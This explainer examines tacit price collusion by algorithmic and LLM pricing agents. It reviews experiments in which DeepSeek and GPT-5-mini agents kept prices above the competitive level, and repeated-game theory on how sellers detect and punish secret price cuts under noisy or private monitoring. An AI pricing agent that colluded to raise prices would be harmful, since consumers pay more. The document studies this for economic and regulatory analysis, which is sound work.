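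Keppo and colleagues applied this test to pricing. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers. The study used the example market and a prompt with much the same information as Fish and colleagues' prompt, plus a discount factor. The prompt did not include the number of rounds.

Keppo and colleagues prompted patient agents with a discount factor δ of 0.95 and myopic agents with a δ of 0, so that only the current round counted for the myopic ones. They ran each pairing 10 times for up to 1,000 rounds. They stopped a run and counted its prices as converged once the two prices had differed by no more than 5% of the lower one for 100 rounds in a row. This rule measures how close the prices are to each other, not how high they are, so a competitive pair can satisfy it as easily as a collusive one.

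Before the main runs, they checked that the model could set prices competently. Given the demand formula in a one-round market, it came within 5% of the right price in at least 42 of 50 trials. When it was the only seller and didn't have the formula, it settled at 1.82, close to the best price.

They later repeated the patience experiments with GPT-5-mini, a proprietary OpenAI model, using five runs per pairing.

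| Pairing | DeepSeek average price | Relative to 1.47 | GPT-5-mini average price | Relative to 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | +22% | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% | 2.00 | +36% |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | about 0% | 1.05 | −29% |

The DeepSeek pairs with matching horizons behaved consistently with the theorem. Sustaining a price of 1.80 requires a δ of at least 0.26, well below 0.95, and two sellers with a δ of 0 should charge 1.47 because only current-round profit counts. But 0 and 0.95 are so far apart that the experiment cannot show whether behaviour changes near the threshold. Prompts with δ values of 0.2 and 0.5 would be a much better test, since grim trigger supports 1.80 at 0.5 but not at 0.2.

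GPT-5-mini reproduced the ordering, but its price levels are hard to reconcile with profit maximisation at either discount factor. The patient agents priced at 2.31 and earned about 0.240 each per potential customer, barely more than the competitive 0.223 and well below the 0.337 available at 1.92. Grim trigger can narrowly sustain 2.31, since the critical δ is 0.94 and the prompt set δ to 0.95, but two sellers would have no reason to prefer that price to 1.92. The myopic agents priced at 1.05 and earned about 0.023 each. Either one could have more than tripled its profit in that same round by raising its price to 1.33, and an agent with a true δ of 0 would have done so. GPT-5-mini may have taken the zero as a cue to undercut.

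Fish and colleagues tested a vaguer instruction by changing the goal in the prompt that had produced their lower prices. They told the agent to maximise profit over many periods while always preferring earlier profit to later profit. Prices averaged 1.685 over 12 runs, compared with 1.689 under the original prompt, although theory predicts a drop for rational sellers and an earlier laboratory study had found one in people. They present the result as a sign that high prices are robust.

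The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new prompt gave no value for δ. Every seller with a δ below 1 prefers earlier profit, and sustaining a price of 1.69 requires a δ of only about 0.17. A rational agent could therefore have followed the instruction without changing its price. The agents' notes suggest that the wording had an effect, but opposite to the one intended. Notes written under the discounting prompt were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model attend to it more.

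Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents, and report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. These percentages all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, although the competitive price falls as sellers enter. Measured against the competitive price for each number of sellers, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. In the three-agent market, all the agents charged the full monopoly price of 2.00. The five-agent market never met the convergence rule, but even its lowest-priced agent ended well above the competitive price on average. Prices moved closer to the competitive level as the number of sellers rose from three to five, but impatience cannot be the reason, because the agents' δ of 0.95 exceeds the critical δ in all of these markets.

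### One patient seller and one myopic seller

The results for mixed pairs, with one patient and one myopic agent, fit the model of Keppo and colleagues worst. In their model, a single myopic seller brings prices down to 1.47, because both sellers must reach the critical δ to sustain higher prices. Prices in the mixed DeepSeek pairs stayed 10% above that level. In a representative run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60.

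Much of the mismatch comes from the model's restriction to two prices. If sellers can choose any price, a myopic seller's best reply to a rival at 1.64 is about 1.55, not 1.47. A patient seller that holds its price at 1.64 then earns 0.237 a round, compared with the competitive 0.223, while the myopic seller earns 0.295. The patient seller could earn more for one round by dropping to about 1.50. But if both sellers would charge 1.47 from then on, the drop would not raise its total discounted profit as long as its δ is at least 0.54. The myopic seller does not need to be deterred, because it is already making its best reply.

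So the theory allows prices above the competitive level even when only one seller is patient. In this case, they would be about 8% higher on average. The DeepSeek agents came close to that outcome. The myopic agent charged slightly more than its best reply, but this reduced its profit by less than 1%, a loss it could easily have missed in a record of past sales.

The same explanation fails for GPT-5-mini, whose mixed pairs averaged 2.00. Against a rival at 2.00, a seller that cares only about the current round should charge 1.69, which raises its profit from 0.333 to 0.437. No punishment can deter a seller with a δ of 0, so the folk theorem's mechanism cannot explain why that agent's price stayed up. Simpler programs can also keep prices high without that mechanism. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by John Asker and colleagues on myopic Q-learning sellers, whose prices fell to the competitive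 level once the programs also evaluated what they would have earned at prices they had not charged.

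## Price cuts seen late, rarely or through noise

The thresholds so far assume perfect monitoring, in which every seller sees all past prices and can respond to a cut in the next round. Many sellers know less. A shop may collect its rivals' prices only once a week, miss coupon discounts, or see only a market-wide sales figure that also changes for reasons other than price cuts.

G is the one-round gain from the best price cut, and H is the loss in each later round of competitive pricing. At the monopoly price in the example market, G is about 0.075 and H is about 0.114. The results use unrounded profits.

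### Cuts seen late

Suppose a rival takes L rounds to respond to a cut. A seller that undercuts then earns π_D for L rounds, not just one, before competitive pricing begins. Keeping the price is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ G / (G + H),

and the right-hand side is the familiar 0.39. If the rival responds in the very next round, L is 1 and nothing has changed. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the same condition for any oligopoly of identical firms. They count only the extra rounds of delay, so a lag of zero in their notation is an L of 1 here.

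At a δ of 0.95, sellers can keep the monopoly price as long as responses to a price cut take no more than 18 rounds. They can keep lower prices even when responses take longer.

| Price both sellers keep | Longest delay at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 1.60 | 45 rounds |
| 1.70 | 34 rounds |
| 1.80 | 26 rounds |
| 1.92 | 18 rounds |
| 2.00 | 14 rounds |

A delay in responding to price cuts lowers the highest price that punishment can support, but that price stays above the competitive level of 1.47 because undercutting a price just above that level gains a seller almost nothing. Even if responses took 100 rounds, sellers could keep a price of about 1.48.

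How heavily a seller discounts the future over the whole delay matters more than the number of rounds. The longest delay that can still sustain high prices is nearly ten years at an interest rate of 10% a year, as calculated earlier, but about four weeks if products stay on sale for only a month on average. A shop that collects its rivals' prices once a week is well within both limits.

A seller can also react slowly to data it already has. Some of the agents that Bichler and colleagues ran choose new price probabilities only about every 25 rounds. If such an agent were in the example market with a δ of 0.95 and could not respond between revisions, a rival that undercut it right after a revision would earn extra profit for 25 rounds. That delay is too long to sustain the monopoly price but just short enough to sustain a price of 1.80. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that large, rare orders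 have roughly the same effect as a delay, because the next chance to punish is far off.

### Cuts that go unnoticed

Now suppose the rival may miss a price cut. The detection probability ρ is the chance that it notices a cut in the round it happens. If it misses the cut then, it never finds out later. There are no false alarms, so nobody punishes a seller that kept its price.

A single cut gains G at once. With probability ρ it also starts permanent competitive pricing, which costs H in every later round, a loss worth δH/(1 − δ) today. With probability 1 − ρ the high price simply continues. The cut does not pay if G is at most ρδH/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

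δ ≥ G / (G + ρH).

A seller that plans to keep cutting until its rival notices faces the same choice in every round, so the condition applies to that plan too.

| Chance that the rival notices a cut | δ needed for the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.87 |
| 3.4% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.98 |

At a δ of 0.95, the monopoly price holds as long as the rival catches at least about one price cut in 29. At that detection rate, a seller that undercut every round would go 29 rounds on average before being caught, yet a fixed delay of 29 rounds would be too long to deter it. Random detection deters better because it sometimes comes early, when lost profits are discounted least.

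Keppo and colleagues reach the same formula in their two-price model, but that model omits the best cut, so it would give a limit of 1.4% instead of 3.4%. They also let the sellers differ in what they can see. The patience a seller needs then depends on how well its rival can observe it. If one seller sees every price and the other sees none, punishment can deter the seller without data, but the seller with full data can undercut without being punished. Their model assumes that when one seller detects a cut, both learn of it and know that the price war has begun. The analysis gets much harder when each seller has only its own evidence.

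For an LLM pricing agent, a price cut counts toward ρ only if it appears in the prompt, the model treats it as a cut rather than ordinary price variation, and the agent changes its next prices in response. An agent that receives every rival price but never responds deters no one from cutting, so its ρ in this formula is zero.

Sellers who want to hide a price cut from rivals still need customers to see it. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that a cut unknown to potential customers would mostly just lower the price for existing ones. They find that better-informed customers affect collusion in two opposing ways. A cut attracts more buyers, which makes cutting more tempting, but the price war that follows is also fiercer, which deters cutting. Making prices easier to compare therefore need not make collusion harder, even ignoring that rivals can read the same comparison sites.

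### Inferring a cut from lost customers

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), Stigler treated secret price cuts as the central problem of any price agreement. He argued that if sellers detect cuts slowly and incompletely, they must keep prices close to the competitive level so that a seller gains little by cheating. The delay table shows the same pattern.

Stigler also worked out which price cuts can stay secret. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount. If a seller gives the discount to n customers, the chance that the rival hears of at least one is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 customers and almost 100% for 1,000. Secret discounts therefore go to a few large buyers. Stigler expected collusion to hold against small customers even where it fails against chain stores and industrial buyers. He expected it to work especially well against governments that open sealed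 bids in public, and badly in construction, where the important buyers keep changing. By this reasoning, an online shop with one posted price can hide almost no price cuts from its rivals, while a supplier that negotiates each contract may be able to hide many.

A seller that cannot find out its rivals' prices can still notice that it is losing customers. Some customers leave even without a price cut, so Stigler asked how many a rival could take without arousing suspicion. By his criterion, a seller suspects a rival when its own losses of regular buyers and that rival's gains are each one standard deviation above usual. With two sellers, 20 buyers and a 95% chance that each buyer returns to its usual supplier, a price cutter could raise its sales by 6.9% before its rival would suspect it. With 400 buyers, it could raise them by only 1.5%. The evidence improves roughly with the square root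 of the number of buyers, because random departures average out.

But chance alone would produce the suspicious pattern about one time in ten. A seller that started a price war whenever it saw the pattern would regularly punish a rival that had done nothing.

### Price wars that start without a cut

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel can survive such mistakes. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and cannot see each other's output. They all see the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. This is public monitoring, in which every firm receives the same noisy signal.

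The firms hold output down until the price drops below a trigger level. They then produce competitive quantities for a set number of rounds before returning to the lower output. If the trigger level and the length of the price war are right, no firm ever overproduces. Weak demand therefore starts every price war, and the firms can infer this. They still have to carry out the price war, because a firm that expected low prices to go unpunished would start to overproduce.

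The same logic yields a formula for the example market. After each round, suppose both sellers see an alarm and learn nothing else about each other's prices. The alarm goes off with probability α if both kept the monopoly price, and with a higher probability β if one of them cut. If an alarm leads to permanent competitive pricing, sellers can keep the monopoly price when

δ ≥ G / ((1 − α)G + (β − α)H).

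With no false alarms, α is zero and this reduces to the condition for missed cuts.

False alarms also cost the sellers money, even if neither ever cuts. To deter a cut, a price war must do enough damage that the extra risk of one, β − α, outweighs the gain G. Honest sellers suffer that same damage with probability α in every round. The mildest price war that still deters cuts therefore costs each seller an average of

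G × α / (β − α)

per round. This cost does not depend on δ, so patience cannot reduce it. The table applies both formulas with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Chance of an alarm after a cut | δ needed with permanent punishment | Share of the extra collusive profit that sellers can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 93% |
| 20% | 0.85 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.97 | 35% |
| 8% | no δ is high enough | none |

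In general, punishment can support the monopoly price in this market only if an alarm is at least 1.65 times as likely after a price cut as without one. The required ratio is smaller at lower prices, and at a price of 1.60 about 1.1 is enough because a cut gains so little.

Grim trigger is wasteful here because a single false alarm ends collusion for good. With a δ of 0.95, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 50% chance of catching a cut, that would happen after 20 rounds on average and lose about half of the extra profit from collusion. A two-round price war still deters cuts and preserves 92% of the extra profit. The price records would show long stretches at 1.92, broken now and then by two rounds at 1.47. These breaks help keep the price high, although someone reading the records might mistake them for bursts of competition.

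Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found the most profitable scheme for firms in Green and Porter's model if they all behave alike after every history. It needs just two production levels and two ranges of market price. In the collusive phase, firms produce less than the competitive quantity, and a low enough price starts a price war. During the war, they produce far more than the competitive quantity, because a very low price makes a return to collusion more likely. This punishment is harsher than Green and Porter's, so firms can reserve it for stronger evidence of cheating, which appears less often.

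*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), a later paper by the same economists, extended the method beyond cartels. The method uses "self-generating" sets of payoffs. Players can achieve every payoff in such a set by choosing suitable actions today and then receiving a future payoff from the same set that depends on the signal. This turns an endless game into a series of one-round problems. The solutions include "bang-bang" ones, in which each signal leads only to an extreme future payoff. In the cartel, this means the firms do better to ignore mildly suspicious evidence and save the full price war for the worst evidence than to respond to mild suspicion with a mild punishment.

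### Evidence about who cut

A price war reduces the punisher's profit as well as the cheat's, so false alarms are expensive. If the sellers could tell which of them had probably cut its price, they could shift future profit from that seller to the other and keep their joint profit almost intact.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a folk theorem for noisy public signals. If players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs above the minmax can arise in equilibrium, including full collusion, provided the signal meets two identifiability conditions. Any deviation must change the probabilities of the possible signals, or nobody could ever detect it. Deviations by two different players must also not change those probabilities in exactly the same way.

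In the example market, a noisy report on each seller's sales meets the second condition, but a noisy report on total sales does not. When one seller cuts from the monopoly price to 1.66, its share of potential customers rises from 36% to 62% and its rival's falls to 22%, so a report on each seller's sales is evidence of which one cut. Total sales rise from 73% of potential customers to 84% whichever seller cuts, so a report on the total can show that one of them probably cut, but not which one.

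With the seller-by-seller report, the suspect could charge slightly more than the other seller for some rounds, so that customers drift back to that seller. A false alarm then transfers profit between the sellers instead of destroying it, and over a long enough period the mistakes tend to even out. *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004) studies markets in which firms hide their prices but can see each other's sales, as in the vitamin and lysine cartels. In these markets, schemes that treat firms differently can sustain collusion, but price wars that treat all firms alike cannot sustain any.

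Two pricing agents that can't communicate would have trouble setting up such a scheme, because both would have to recognise which of them was under suspicion, how much it owed, and when it had paid. Matching a rival's price cut is a much simpler rule to arrive at independently.

### Why fast repricing can make collusion harder

Frequent repricing moves the per-round discount factor δ towards 1. With exact information, it helps sellers collude because they can respond to a price cut sooner, but noise can reverse this effect. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that the scope for collusion between two firms selling the same product disappears as they adjust output more and more often in response to a continuously noisy market price.

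A reading taken over a short time is mostly noise. Suppose a price cut in the example market would shift the daily average of a public index by one standard deviation, and the sellers raise the alarm when the average is at least two standard deviations from its normal level in that direction. The alarm then has a 2.3% chance of going off without a cut and a 15.9% chance with one. By the formula above, sufficiently patient sellers could keep about 89% of the extra collusive profit.

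Suppose they instead read the index and reprice 100 times a day. A cut shifts each reading by the same amount as before, but the readings have ten times the standard deviation of the daily average, so the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation. With the same cutoff of two standard deviations, the alarm goes off 2.3% of the time without a cut and 2.9% with one. A cut therefore makes the alarm about 1.26 times as likely, well short of the 1.65 times needed to sustain the monopoly price.

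A stricter alarm would not let sellers sustain that price. With a cutoff of five standard deviations, the ratio rises above 1.65, but the alarm would go off only about once in two million rounds even if a seller cut its price every round. To deter a cut, a price war would have to cost the seller more than five million times what the cut gained in one round. At an interest rate of 10% a year, losing all future profit would cost a seller only about 1.7 million times that gain.

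Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove the general version. Halving the length of a round halves what a firm can gain by cheating in it, so the extra risk of punishment needed to deter cheating also falls by about half. But the risk of a false alarm falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the round's length. As rounds get very short, price wars triggered by mistake cancel all the gains from collusion.

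Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why it doesn't work for firms to ignore single readings and judge each other on the daily average. A firm that has seen good readings all morning knows that the day's average is probably safe, so it can cheat in the afternoon. If the morning readings were bad, both firms would cut back to improve the average and avoid a price war, and each would bear only part of the cost. This gives each firm more reason to cheat in the morning. The firms would be better off if neither could react until the evening.

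Their numerical example uses an interest rate of 10% a year and noise so strong that a day's average price varies by about as much as the monopoly price. Each firm earns 0.111 under competition and would earn 0.125, or 12.5% more, under full collusion. If the firms adjust their output 100 times a year, about twice a week, no equilibrium raises profit more than 1.5% above the competitive level. Very infrequent adjustment also hurts collusion, because a firm that cheats profits for a long time before the others can respond, so the firms do best at some frequency in between.

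A lower interest rate still makes collusion easier. As it approaches zero with the length of a round fixed, the firms can get arbitrarily close to full collusion. Two markets with the same δ of 0.9997 can therefore have very different chances of collusion, depending on whether that δ comes from a low interest rate or short rounds. Computing δ from a daily repricing schedule and comparing it with 0.39 implicitly assumes that the sellers see each other's prices clearly.

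The impossibility result depends on several assumptions:

- Information arrives continuously, without sudden events. A customer who forwards a rival's secret quote is a sudden event, and collusion can survive frequent moves when cheating makes such bad news more likely. The economists Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce had shown this in 1991.
- The firms see new information promptly. If data come late or only at fixed intervals, as in an industry survey, firms can judge a longer stretch of behaviour at once.
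- The signal depends only on total output, so it cannot identify the cheat. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect collusion to remain very limited if the firms have separate signals that are hard to tell apart, but to become easier as the signals grow more distinct.

In the first formula in this section, sellers see prices exactly, and late data make collusion harder because a cheat profits for longer. Under the second assumption, a delay can make collusion easier when the data are noisy, because it forces the sellers to wait for better evidence. A regulator that required sellers to publish only delayed, averaged figures could therefore help or hinder a cartel, depending on what the sellers knew before.

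The lysine cartel seems to have learned this by experience. Its members first tried to police a target price and failed. European executives blamed the American producer ADM, which was overproducing. The members then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that had sold more than its allotment was supposed to buy from those that had sold less. This was slower than watching the market price, but it identified which company was cheating.

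Pricing software makes it harder for firms to commit to waiting before reacting. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider firms that secretly choose how often they can react, and find that each would choose to react as fast as possible, which destroys their collusion. Two agents that can reprice at any moment face much the same problem.

The result has little relevance where rivals can look up a shop's exact price, because they can see any cut without noise and tell who made it. It is more relevant where agents see only an average price or total volume, as in some commodity and wholesale markets.

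### People under noisy monitoring

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long subjects had to wait before they could change output. Subjects repeatedly chose how much to produce in a game with no fixed end and saw only a noisy market price. Reacting quickly, which helps collusion when players see each other's choices, no longer helped under noise. This supports the theory's main point, although losing an advantage is milder than the complete collapse of collusion that Sannikov and Skrzypacz derive in the limit.

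Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. Subjects saw a public signal of what both players had done, and the amount of noise in the signal differed between versions of the experiment. Payoffs fell as the noise rose, as theory predicts. Subjects earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and more than it when there was a lot. The strategy that best fits their choices is to compare the latest signal with a single cutoff and cooperate or punish accordingly.

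When people could see past moves clearly, cooperation declined wherever it could not be an equilibrium. Under heavy noise, however, Aoyagi and Fréchette's subjects cooperated more than equilibrium could explain, which makes it harder to use the folk theorem to rule out collusion. One possible reason for the extra cooperation is that noise also hides the gains from cheating, so players take longer to learn that cheating is profitable.

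People also seem to punish less quickly when monitoring is noisy. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), subjects played the same game with perfect monitoring, with a noisy public signal, or with separate noisy signals for each player. They sustained cooperation in all three settings. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient under noise than under perfect monitoring, and this leniency reduced the damage from false alarms.

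### Learning programs under noisy monitoring

Q-learning programs can discover something close to Green and Porter's scheme by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, placed such programs in a version of Green and Porter's market, where they could not see each other's choices and random changes in demand also moved the market price. Nobody told the programs to collude and they could not communicate, but given enough time to finish learning, they colluded, and low prices set off price wars.

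These price wars were harshest at the start and then faded gradually, unlike the sudden switches in the theoretically best scheme. They broke out both after one program deviated and after demand fell by chance, as the theory requires when programs cannot tell the two apart. The experiment shows that noise by itself does not stop programs from learning to punish. The condition about learning time limits what the experiment implies for real firms, because a Q-learning program has to try its options many times and noise makes each trial less informative.

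Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied Q-learning programs that trade a financial asset. Trading cautiously in this market is equivalent to keeping a high price. An investor with private information about an asset's value reveals some of it with every large order, because the order moves the market price. If all informed investors hold back, they keep their advantage and earn more together, but each could gain for a while by trading more aggressively. Orders from uninformed traders also move the price, and this noise hides what the informed investors do.

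The programs sustained profits above the competitive level in two ways, without agreement or communication. When noise was low, they learned price triggers, responding to suspicious price movements with aggressive trading. When noise was high, price movements revealed too little for this to work, but profits stayed high because the programs' learning was biased in similar ways.

Such a bias can arise because a program stops choosing actions that appear to do badly. Suppose aggressive trading is the more profitable choice but loses money a few times through bad luck. The program lowers its estimate of aggressive trading, avoids it, and so never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Good luck does not have the same lasting effect, because the program keeps repeating a choice that looks good, and the later results soon correct its estimate. Several programs with the same learning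 rule will tend to make the same error and all end up trading cautiously.

Yang (2025), who discussed the trading study at a workshop, contrasts the price-trigger equilibrium with an "experience-based" one, in which each program's estimates match the results it keeps seeing but may be wrong about actions it no longer tries. Such a program could raise its profit by deviating, and the other programs would not punish it.

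The high-noise result suggests that hiding information from pricing agents may not be enough to prevent high prices. Once ρ is low enough or α is close enough to β, the folk theorem no longer supports the monopoly price, but prices then fall only if the agents learn that undercutting is profitable. An LLM agent keeps no table of estimated values, so it may not share the traders' bias, but it could still treat a few unlucky rounds in its price record as a reason never to try a lower price again.

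## Markets where each seller has only private evidence

Some sellers never learn what their rivals charge. When suppliers quote each buyer separately, or shops send out personal discount codes, each seller sees little besides its own sales. Economists call this private monitoring, because each seller has some evidence about its rivals' prices that the others cannot see.

Suppose the example market has 20 potential customers a month, and each asks sellers A and B for a private quote. If both quote 1.92, B averages 7.3 sales a month. If A secretly quotes 1.66, B's average falls to 4.3. B might call any month with four or fewer sales a bad month. By the demand formula, B has a bad month 9% of the time if A keeps its price up and 56% of the time if A cuts it. A bad month is therefore fairly good evidence that A cut its price, but only B has that evidence.

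### Why a bad month is hard to act on

With public noise, both sellers see the signal that triggers a price war, so they start it together. With private evidence, A doesn't know that B has had a bad month. If A kept its price up, it has probably had a good month, because the two compete for the same 20 customers. When B makes four sales by bad luck, A makes about nine on average. A then has no reason to be suspicious and will quote 1.92 again.

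B must now decide whether to start a price war. High prices are stable only if a seller cannot profit by undercutting a rival that quotes 1.92 and suspects nothing. B believes A is such a rival, so B would not profit from a price war and does better to attribute the bad month to bad luck. But if B always does that, A can cut its price without being punished.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, makes the argument precise with a two-round game. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the players earn 3 each if both choose "good", 1 each if both choose "bad", and nothing if they choose differently. If they see each other's first move, both can cooperate and plan to choose "bad" after any defection. If each player instead gets a signal of the other's move, and the two signals err independently, Wolitzky proves that both players defect in the first round of every equilibrium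 in which each has a single best choice. In an equilibrium with cooperation, neither player would defect, so each would attribute a bad signal to error, however rare errors are, and ignore it.

The threat of punishment works again if the two sellers' signals nearly always agree, even though the signals are slightly noisy. A seller who sees a bad signal can then expect that the other has seen one too. Two sellers with accurate but separate evidence can therefore find it harder to collude than two sellers with less accurate evidence that they share.

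Hitoshi Matsushima extended the negative result to infinitely repeated games in 1991. His result requires that signals are independent, that sellers don't randomise, and that each seller acts the same way whenever it holds the same beliefs about its rival. An LLM agent might easily break the last condition, because a run of poor sales in its prompt could change its price even if those sales gave no information about what the rival would do next.

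### Letting sellers compare notes

Communication can help sellers collude because reporting private evidence gives them shared information to act on, but they need a reason to report honestly. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, construct equilibria in which sellers voluntarily report what they have seen, and prove folk theorems for patient players. With three or more sellers, A's report can determine how B and C share future profit without affecting A's own, so A gains nothing by lying. This works only if A's evidence can distinguish a price cut by B from one by C.

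With only two sellers, there is no third party to take that role. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) shows that sellers can lower the cost of deterring price cuts by delaying their reports. It obtains a folk theorem like Friedman's for three or more sellers and nearly full collusion for two.

In the example above, delaying reports reduces the losses from false alarms. Suppose the sellers report every two months, and A faces a price war only if B had a bad month in both. False alarms then occur in fewer than 1% of two-month blocks, compared with 9% of single months. The price war has to be about eleven times as costly to deter a price cut, because a cut in one month leads to war only if the other month is also bad. Even so, false alarms cost honest sellers half as much per month.

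The scheme depends on A not knowing, halfway through, how B's test is going. If A could tell that B's first month had been good, it could safely cut its price in the second. Compte assumes that the sellers' signals are essentially independent, so A can't infer B's results from its own. The signals aren't independent in the 20-customer market, where a very good month for A suggests a bad one for B.

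### Collusion without messages

Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way to sustain cooperation without reports. Each seller randomizes its response to its evidence, with probabilities set so that its rival earns the same expected profit whether or not it cuts its price. Either price is then a best response whatever the rival has seen, so a seller doesn't need to guess what that was.

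For the example market, suppose that the sellers may quote only 1.92 or 1.47 and that δ is 0.95 per month. Each seller then follows two rules:

- While quoting 1.92, drop to 1.47 with a 2% chance after any month with four sales or fewer.
- While quoting 1.47, return to 1.92 with a 6% chance after any month with 13 sales or more.

These numbers come from solving the indifference equations in Wolitzky's lecture with the market's sales probabilities. If both sellers start at 1.92, they keep about 97% of the extra profit from collusion.

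The rules work only if their probabilities are exact. At a δ of 0.96, the chance of dropping to 1.47 should be 1.6%, not 2%. The rules also fail if the sellers can choose other prices. A cut to 1.66 earns more than twice the one-round gain of a cut to 1.47 and is less likely to give the rival a bad month, so a 2% response would not deter it. Ely and Välimäki's theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma with sufficiently accurate monitoring. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) shows that strategies of this type do not give a folk theorem in most other games, even as the noise approaches zero.

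Two pricing agents would have trouble finding these rules by trial and error. B's 2% affects A's incentives but not B's own profit, because A's behaviour leaves B indifferent too. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to earn more would therefore get no feedback pointing towards 2%. The agents of Bichler and colleagues that choose price probabilities could follow such rules, but they would need a reason other than higher profit to adopt them.

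Theorists have doubts about these equilibria too. Wolitzky asks why a seller that is indifferent would let an uninformative bad month decide its price, when any small preference of its own could decide it instead. *(Ab)using Indifference* (2026) generalises this criticism to a wider range of models. Several results show how much depends on the answer:

- Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, adds small random shocks to what players prefer each period and limits them to strategies that sort past events into finitely many categories. If the private signals are sufficiently connected, every equilibrium consists of one-round equilibria, which in the example market means a price of 1.47. An LLM agent with a prompt of limited length has finitely many possible prompts, so it meets the limit on memory.
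- *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) requires a strategy to remain optimal at every sufficiently high δ, which makes finely balanced randomising hard to sustain. With independent private signals, *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* finds only one-round equilibrium play in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. A rival could not tune its responses to an LLM agent whose prompt gives no value for δ.

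For years, it was unknown whether a folk theorem holds for private monitoring in general when players don't exchange messages. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that it does for nearly all two-player games in which each player can receive enough different signals. Sugaya (2011), an earlier version for any number of players, also requires that players' payoffs can vary independently, a condition Fudenberg and Maskin used too. For two sellers with 10 possible prices each, the proof in that version requires each seller to distinguish at least 30 levels of sales, but a seller with 20 customers a month can see only 21.

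The strategies divide the game into long review phases. At the start of each phase, a seller chooses either a generous or a harsh plan towards its rival, and is indifferent between the two. The sellers tell each other which plan they chose, play many rounds while collecting evidence, then report what they saw. They have no separate channel, so they encode these messages in their actions, and each must decode the other's messages from its own noisy signals. The 2011 version describes these strategies in 53 sections, 38 of them in supplementary material.

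Sugaya's theorem therefore shows that the lack of a message channel doesn't rule out collusion between patient sellers. But it gives little reason to expect collusion from two LLM agents built independently, because they would need to use the same code, timetable and statistical tests.

People can manage with something much simpler, as the lenient strategies in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues show.

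### How much talking adds

Sugaya's result applies to sellers whose δ is close enough to 1. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, study how much sellers can earn at a given δ. They use Stigler's model of secret price cuts, in which sellers see only their own sales. If those sales are noisy enough, every equilibrium without messages falls short of the monopoly profit by at least a fixed amount. When sellers can exchange messages, even ones that nobody can verify, some equilibria come close to the monopoly profit.

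The limit without messages comes from considering a very simple way to cheat, which is to cut the price and keep it low for good. The rival can react only to its own sales. Let η be the most that a cut can change the probability of any event in the rival's monthly sales. After t months, the rival's behaviour can differ from what it would have been with probability at most tη. Weighting the months by δ gives a simplified version of the bound:

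average gain from cutting ≤ η × R × δ/(1 − δ)

where R is the most that the rival's reaction could cost the cheat in one month. If the gain exceeds the right-hand side, the cheat comes out ahead whatever punishment strategy the rival uses.

Suppose η is 2%, δ is 0.7 and prices cannot go below cost. The bound then limits a nearly constant price in the example market to about 1.66, so the sellers could not stay close to 1.92.

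In Awaya and Krishna's model, sellers can talk to each other. The model assumes that their sales move together when they charge similar prices, because the same swings in demand affect both, and that this link weakens when their prices differ. For example, suppose each seller labels every month "high" or "low", with equal chances. If both keep their prices up, the labels match 95% of the time. If one cuts its price, the labels become unrelated, but the rival's chance of a low month rises only from 50% to 52%.

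1. At the end of each month, both sellers announce their labels at the same time. If the labels differ, they start a price war.
2. An honest seller does best by telling the truth, because its true label matches the rival's 95% of the time.
3. A seller that has cut its price no longer knows what its rival will announce. Its best lie is to say "low" every time, which matches only 52% of the time.

A secret cut therefore raises the chance of a price war from 5% to 48%, although it barely changes the rival's sales. By the false-alarm formulas for public signals, the sellers need a δ of only 0.62 and keep about 92% of the extra profit from collusion. The evidence comes from comparing the two sellers' sales, which neither can do without hearing from the other.

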